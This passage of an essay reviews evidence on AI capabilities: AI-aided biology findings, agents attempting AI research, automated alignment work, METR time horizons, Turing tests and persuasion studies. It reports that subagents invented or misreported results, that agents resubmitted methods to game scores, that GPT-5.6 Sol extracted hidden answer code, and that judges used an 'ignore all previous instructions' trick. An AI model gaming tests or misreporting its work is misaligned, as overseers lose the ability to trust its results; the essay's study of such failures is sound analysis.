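In November 2026, Anthropic reported a result with better laboratory evidence. The result concerns vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles. Biologists discovered them in rat cells in 1986 and still don't know what they do. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. They found relatives in 29 large groups of bacteria and in phages.

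The researchers then made fifteen of these proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. Seven formed particles that looked like vaults under an electron microscope, and a more detailed imaging method confirmed four, according to Thomas in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D*. The team worked out the full three-dimensional structure for one phage protein. The structure has 96 copies of the protein, while a human vault has 78. Claude ran the image processing under the researchers' direction and had a first complete model after 34 hours. It also proposed a laboratory protocol that delayed the project by two weeks, and it once left out a step, which left the image mixed with its own mirror image.

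Outside scientists mostly praised the experiments. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said that earlier work had hinted at vault proteins in bacteria and phages, and that the advance was showing that the particles actually form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

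| Stage | ART | AI co-scientist | Robin | Vaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Anthropic's scientists | Imperial team | FutureHouse staff | Anthropic's scientists, apparently |
| Proposing the idea | Claude | Imperial team first, then the co-scientist | Robin | Earlier work hinted at it; Claude helped find candidates |
| Designing the experiments | Anthropic's scientists | Imperial team | Robin | Anthropic's scientists, with a faulty protocol from Claude |
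| Running the experiments | People | People | People | People |
| Interpreting the results | Claude wrote the first report; people made the final interpretation | Imperial team | Robin analyzed the data | Claude processed images; people corrected them |
| Experimental result | Short RNAs exist; function unknown | Hypothesis confirmed | Drug worked in cells | Four of 15 proteins confirmed |

In every case, people chose the question and did the bench work. The bench work matters less than choosing the question in judging whether these systems are intelligent, since many good scientists rarely do it themselves. But Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says that good students do fiddly, one-off laboratory tasks almost by instinct and that robots aren't close to doing them. A system that only plans experiments may never learn which plans fail at the bench, and Claude's two-week mistake with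 the vaults was an example of this problem.

### Whose idea was it?

An AI system can get an idea from its training text or from the material people give it for the task, or it can work the idea out from the data. A transcript of its work doesn't always show which of these happened, because something the model learned in training can affect its choices without appearing in what it writes. People also forget where they heard things, but an LLM has read more than any person.

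Anthropic could run a simple test for ART by asking the model, without giving it any DNA or a search tool, what lies next to the enzyme in these phages. If the model described the repeats, it must have learned about them in training. If it couldn't, that would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a model can be influenced by a fact it can't recite.

A better test would put invented rows of repeats beside randomly chosen enzymes in a copy of the database. Nobody's notes could mention these repeats, so if the agents reported them about as often as the real ones, the agents wouldn't need leaked knowledge to find ART. Anthropic could also repeat the search with vaguer instructions. If ART turned up only when the prompt named reverse transcriptases and their partner genes, the scientists would deserve more of the credit for choosing where to look.

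These tests look back at a discovery somebody has already made. The most convincing evidence would come from predictions registered in advance:

1. Several laboratories submit questions that they plan to answer by experiment but haven't yet, so that no paper or private note can contain the result.
2. The AI system and a group of specialists get the same papers and the same time. A second copy of the system also gets the laboratory's notes, to show how much the notes contribute.
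3. Everyone states a specific prediction and how confident they are in it. An outside body seals and dates the predictions.
4. The laboratories run the experiments without seeing the predictions, and the outside body publishes every prediction, including the wrong ones.

Suppose ten questions each have five possible answers. Someone guessing at random would get two right on average, and seven or more right less than once in 1,000 tries. But published work makes some answers much more likely than others, so the specialists are a fairer comparison than chance. If the system and the specialists both got seven right, familiarity with the literature could explain the system's score. If the specialists got only three, it would be hard to argue that the system's answers were obvious from published work.

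The co-scientist case resembles one question from such a test, except that the answer already existed and nobody had sealed any predictions. ART would be a good first subject because its function is still unknown. Claude and Mestre's group could each commit now to a prediction about whether the enzyme copies the short RNAs and what the partner protein does.

No outside laboratory appears to have fully replicated any of the four results, and the papers on ART and vaults came out before passing peer review. The co-scientist's hypothesis comes closest to independent replication, since its supporting experiments didn't depend on the AI system. For ART, the closest may be Mestre's unpublished work. If his data show the same repeats and RNAs, they will support Anthropic's description of ART but weaken the company's claim to have found it first.

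## Carrying a research project from question to paper

Scientists had already chosen where to look when Claude found the repeats beside the enzyme, and people ran the experiments that followed. A researcher who carries out a whole project also has to decide what to try, notice when a result is wrong, and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. AI research is a convenient field for testing whether a system can do all this, because an agent can run most of the experiments on a computer.

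### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question and couldn't have memorized the answer or found it online. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

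One question was whether researchers can measure and control an LLM's personality traits by adjusting its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. New data often differ from the data a model was trained on, and the alarm should go off only when the difference makes the predictions worse.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access. The researchers stepped in three times: they fixed a bug in the harness, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments.

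The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the traits paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the traits paper, thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits, which included "cheerful" and "formal". The agent also measured the traits mainly by counting words from a list. This measure is partly circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed.

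The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "proof by example" and thought the alarm the agent recommended instead was close to published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

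### Abandoning good ideas too early

The agents began well, with first ideas that both authors said resembled their own early approaches. But the traits agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned to explore for 42. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent.

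The agents were better at noticing wrong results. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to reverse the alarm agent's main finding, that agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents (copies to which the main agent assigns part of the work) invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data in their papers.

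The agents also had good evidence that their papers were weak. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and in fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. The reviewer never saw a good paper, so it might reject everything, but its criticisms were specific enough for a capable researcher to act on.

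### How much can two cases show?

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had spent months on their own approaches, and they were co-authors of the study. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The researchers published the reviews so that others can check the verdicts. Some of the faults the reviewers found, such as concluding from a few failures that nothing can work, don't depend on taste.

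The researchers repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol improved on the earlier result by testing its ideas on a real dataset, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little to test the best one properly. The problem is therefore probably not specific to Claude or OpenClaw, though both tests predate Astra.

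A bigger gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days for comparison. Most researchers would probably also fail to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS in that time. The study shows that the agents fell short of a high professional standard, but it doesn't show that they did worse than a doctoral student would have done in a week. Still, a lack of time doesn't explain why the Claude agents gave up their best ideas on the first day.

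### Ten problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Alignment failures are cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers or users intend. The study covered ten such failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including lying under pressure and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

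For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent started again with a new proposal.

The score is based on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes:

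share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Suppose a method raises the score on one benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8, closing half of the gap to a perfect score, and on another from 0.5 to 0.6, closing a fifth. The agents were trying to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which in this case is √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If the score on the second benchmark hadn't improved, the mean would have been zero. That property is a problem in Fourati's measure of AGI, but here it stops an agent from succeeding by improving on only one test. The evaluation also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

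The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The gains also appeared on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the methods didn't eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy with the full harness, for example, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the target score and passed the check for damage to other abilities, and a researcher who had seen that result could have adjusted the method. The agents'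 result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it.

The study has better evidence that the agents didn't need human ideas. They did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's proposal and in another 30 where they chose their own direction. This may be because the problems needed patient adjustment more than originality. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals were versions of one approach already in the literature.

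### Why a clear target helps

The two studies used the same model but gave it very different work.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen, Wen and Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answer an open question in a publishable paper | Raise a score |
| Who designed the tests | The agent | The researchers |
| Feedback | AI reviews of whole drafts | A score after each training run |
| Final judges | Authors of the original papers | Benchmarks and automated audits |
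| Outcome | Both papers rejected | All ten failures reduced |

A score makes it much easier to decide what to do next. The agent can drop or change a method that scores badly, and it can recognize a better one as soon as the result comes in. With an open question, a failed experiment may mean the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small to show it is right. The agents in the first study repeatedly assumed the idea was wrong.

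The alarm question had a natural score, which was how well the alarm picks out harmful changes. But the agent had to build the test itself, and it used mostly artificial data. In the alignment study, people had chosen and checked the benchmarks before the agents started. The choice mattered because when the agents optimized a single benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to new tests. So people had already done one of the hardest parts of the research, working out how to tell whether a method succeeds.

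The target was one difference, but the alignment agents also began each attempt in a fresh session and could see what the others had tried, which may make it easier to abandon a bad idea. They also only had to improve on an untreated model, which is easier than impressing a conference reviewer. A fairer test would give an agent the alarm question again and, after every attempt, a score on a hidden collection of real datasets. If the agent then found a good alarm, its main weakness would be designing tests; otherwise, it would probably be a lack of ideas.

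Agents given a target can also cheat on it. Of 1,601 methods in the alignment study, monitors flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research without a clear check has a worse problem, because it can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice.

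### The AI Scientist and peer review

Peer review is one way to check research that has no score. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about machine learning. *The AI Scientist* (2024) said that the first version could produce hundreds of "interesting, medium-quality papers" in a week. Sakana later arranged with the organizers of a workshop at ICLR, another major AI conference, to submit papers written by a later version to the workshop's reviewers.

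Sakana submitted three papers, and one scored high enough for acceptance. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that three reviewers gave that paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The submitted paper described a change to a language model's training meant to help the model combine familiar parts in new ways, and the difficulty of getting this to work. Sakana withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

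This was a real achievement for 2025, since the system had produced the whole manuscript. But a workshop is less demanding than the main conference, and reviewers don't usually repeat the experiments. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line, so a reviewer with a few hours can miss an error in the code or the fact that a result isn't new.

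Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. This matters more when papers are easy to produce. If each mediocre paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, three submissions give a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one gets in, and ten give a 97% chance.

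Sakana at least disclosed how many papers it had submitted, which companies don't have to do. Without that number, readers can infer little from an acceptance about how often a system does good work. Later in 2025, another company, Intology, reported that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. The main conference has higher standards than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

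### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The companies that build AI models do more AI-assisted research than anyone else, and most of what the public knows about it comes from them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

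OpenAI's own figures suggest that this intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing, because a researcher might change their mind. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended work is probably overrepresented among them, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for research as a whole. OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

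Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means level 4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where a system would also identify the problem itself.

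IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude may overrate its own contribution, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the ratings. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided that Anthropic applied the method in the same way in both months.

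METR, an outside nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

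In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that, on a naive extrapolation from METR's report, AI systems are less than a year from fully automating their own improvement. That may be right, but Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. A company can double its speed with such assistance even if its agents can't yet take an open question all the way to a good paper.

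### Reliability and time horizons

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then has the model attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate.

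The 80% figure is much shorter. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to draw a simple curve of the kind METR uses. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's figures give a k of about 0.81. The curve then predicts success on about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. These are averages over many tasks, so a model at its 50% horizon may solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never.

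Reliability is especially important in research because projects have many steps. If a project has ten stages that must all succeed, and an agent has an independent 80% chance at each, it will complete the project only 11% of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it will pass each stage 96% of the time and complete the project 66% of the time. A second try helps only if the agent knows the first one failed. It can learn this from a score or a proof checker, but may not from a badly designed experiment.

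Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR can no longer measure them precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has too few very long tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as when Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

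Long horizons on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents succeeding only at much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. He thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade the answers. That fits the contrast between the alignment agents and the agents that wrote the rejected papers. But company data have their own biases, since researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may give them harder ones as the models improve.

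## Short conversations with strangers

A program can grade code or check a proof, but judging how well somebody handles a conversation usually takes a person. The best-known test of this kind comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing described a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a machine and a person both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to pick the person.

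Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Typing hides a machine's looks and voice but allows almost any subject. In his sample dialogue, the questioner asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, perhaps because a convincing machine would have to be as slow and careless as a person.

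Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A person pretending to be a computer would be exposed at once by slow arithmetic, and a machine might similarly think in its own way and still not seem human. But he said this objection wouldn't matter if a machine did play well. He therefore treated a pass as much stronger evidence than a failure. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the game as an illustration within Turing's wider argument rather than an end in itself. Practical contests became common only in the 1990s.

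Turing made one testable prediction. He thought that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes, so the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

Chen and colleagues argued that AGI is already here, partly because people took GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time in a modern version of this test. The figure comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.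 Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 rounds.

GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B were each tested with two sets of instructions. The short set contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and background such as recent news. The longer set added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o was tested with the short set only.

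The fourth system was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for keywords and rearranges what the user types. If you wrote "I am worried about my exam", a program like this could ask why you are worried about your exam without representing anything about exams. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, called his own experiment with it a striking form of Turing's test. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

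The table shows how often judges chose each system over the person.

| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona and won 73% of them. If the judges had been guessing, it would probably have won between 44 and 56%. The judges did much worse than guessing, and usually mistook the model for the person. The students could ask about campus life, which gave them an advantage, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in more than two-thirds of the games.

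This test is harder for the machine than most earlier ones because the judge compares the two witnesses directly. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to only one witness. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and real people were human only 67% of the time. A suspicious judge in that version could call every witness a machine, whereas a judge in the newer version knows that exactly one witness is human.

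Turing's 30% is a low threshold. ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific participants, and GPT-4.5 exceeded it overall even without a persona. Jones and Bergen require 50% for a pass, which is more demanding because at that level the judges can't tell the machine from the person at all.

### What the judges asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the witness's job or day. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Interrogators most often explained their choice by citing the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation.

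Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for disrupting LLMs, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but other questions were more popular. They did badly when they asked about the weather or human experiences, probably because a model's training text is full of both. They were also right more often than usual when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something, so a model has to avoid showing much of its knowledge to pass.

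Some of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too unhelpful to be an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Their mistake came partly from their expectations about how AI systems behave, which ELIZA didn't fit.

### What does a pass show?

When judges choose a machine over a real person this often, that is strong evidence that the machine can imitate people in short chats. To win, it has to seem more human than a real person, not just sound plausible.

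Passing as human in a short conversation is weak evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4o did no better at it than ELIZA, which can't write software or explain chemistry as GPT-4o can. GPT-4.5 doubled its win rate when it was told to adopt a persona, which did not improve its reasoning. Neither result would make sense if the test mainly measured intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human.

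The persona also came from people. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models and kept the one that worked best. They reply that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This is a good defense of the claim that the system passed. But they concede that even very capable models can't easily figure out for themselves how to seem human, and working out what a stranger expects is a large part of social skill.

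The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, or about four from each side, and a limit of 300 characters per message. Four short replies can't show whether a witness would follow a complicated story, change its mind for a good reason or remember a promise.

A natural reply is that we don't demand more than a short conversation from people either. We chat with a stranger at a bus stop for two minutes and don't doubt that they understand us. Turing's point, as Jones and Bergen put it, was that if we can't tell a machine from a person, we have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent.

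However, as with Chen and colleagues' version of this argument, so little evidence is enough to judge a stranger only because we already know a lot about people. GPT-4.5 wins by falsely convincing the judge that it is human, so the judge can't use what they know about people to infer its other abilities.

The reply does show that it would be unfair to conclude from a loss that a machine lacks understanding. The people who played against GPT-4.5 lost nearly three-quarters of their games, and nobody would conclude that they lacked understanding. A judge could test understanding with harder questions, but with current models, an excellent answer would suggest that the respondent is a machine.

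### Longer chats, better detectors and voices

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMA had won 65% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass.

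They also leave tests with expert judges to future work. The nearest evidence comes from tests with software as the judge. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had various AI systems pick the conversation with the human witness from each of 557 pairs taken from the five-minute games. The human judges in the original games had been right 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, was right 89% of the time.

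Claude and people both judged less accurately when the models were given a persona. Without it, Claude was right in 96% of cases and people in 69%. With it, Claude was right in 59% and people in 40%, while GPTZero did about as well as before. The conversations therefore still contained signs of a machine that Claude and the human judges missed. Claude's training data may have helped it somewhat, since the data could include text by the older models in the test.

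Better detection of AI systems isn't necessarily evidence about their intelligence. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. GPTZero recognizes statistical patterns in LLM text, which, like a foreign accent, don't show a lack of understanding.

Human speech is harder for AI systems to imitate than human writing. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people recorded conversations of about 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech systems. Another 397 people listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems to be human 7 to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' replies were nearly as coherent as people's, but their speech had a mechanical rhythm, little emotion and few hesitations. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79%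 of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least.

These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may sound better. Their failure is still fairly clear, because the listeners couldn't ask questions, which makes the test easier for a machine. But Turing excluded voices on purpose, because he wanted to test the mind and not the body. A flat tone is little evidence about reasoning, though it would matter to a lonely caller.

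*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes another variation, with several people and several AI systems. It criticizes the classical test for covering only a small part of natural conversation. This seems right, because in most conversations people want something from each other besides proof that they are human.

### Champion debaters against AI

Persuasion is a more practical test of social ability than imitation, because researchers can measure whether the other person changes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Most of the team work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also funded the study.

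In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

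The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Change, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
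| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, which had been 6.0 points in the first experiment, but didn't close it, and the debaters' own improvement could have been chance.

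No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Of the listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

Most of the effect had disappeared by September 2026, when 2,782 of the listeners rated the statements again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months, but it rarely seems to change a person's politics.

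### Raising money for charity

People may say they agree with something and then not act on it, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

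Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is very rough, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between them is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

This is an impressive result against professionals, but the conditions probably didn't suit them. Canvassers presumably rely on their voice and face, and here they could only type. The donation was also small and came out of money the researchers had just given the listeners. When the listeners got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

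### Understanding the listener or typing faster?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to how much information it can deliver. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

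The limit also reduced the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

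This is good evidence that speed and volume explain most of the lead, but the number of claims can't explain all of it. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them. So the debaters probably got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by responding better to the listener. The limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

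Speed also doesn't explain why the slowed AI matched some of the best debaters in the world after hours of coaching. Typing fast wouldn't help a debater who knew nothing about British policy, so the result depends on broad knowledge and the ability to use it in an argument. That is some evidence of general ability, even if the AI's lead came from speed.

The ability is less admirable than it sounds, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners were almost unable to tell when their partner was making things up. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which tested 19 models with over 76,000 participants. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says that prompting and later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did, and that the methods that made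 models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If a prompt can make a model much more persuasive, then persuasiveness, like passing the Turing test, is a poor measure of its intelligence.

The experiments provide little direct evidence about personalization, meaning arguments fitted to a particular listener, because every AI persuader could read and respond to the listener's replies, and no group received the same facts without that adjustment. The indirect evidence mostly favors information as the explanation for the AI's lead. The lead was significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined, and it was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

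But the AI was instructed to provide information, so nobody tested how well it would have done by listening. The listeners were also strangers to their partners. A friend or a family doctor already knows what worries a person, and might do better than both the debaters and the AI.

To test directly whether understanding people helps an AI persuade them, or whether the volume of its claims is enough, researchers could pair people who start with the same opinion. The AI would talk normally to the first person, choosing its claims in response to what they wrote. The second person would get the same claims in the same order, whatever they replied. If both changed their minds equally, the volume of claims would be enough to explain the effect. If the first changed much more, understanding the person would have helped the AI persuade them.

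## Tests of understanding other minds

An AI system can out-persuade a debater by making more claims, so persuasion is only an indirect test of whether it understands people. Psychologists have more direct tests of this ability, which they call theory of mind. The best known is the false-belief test. In one version, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't look inside. The test-taker must then say what Sam thinks is in the bag.

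The answer is chocolate. To get it right, you have to set aside what you know about the bag and consider only what Sam knows. Three-year-olds often can't do this, and say that Sam thinks there is popcorn inside. Her belief has to be false for the test to work, because if the label were correct, a child who ignored Sam and reported the contents would also give the right answer. In another classic version, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back.

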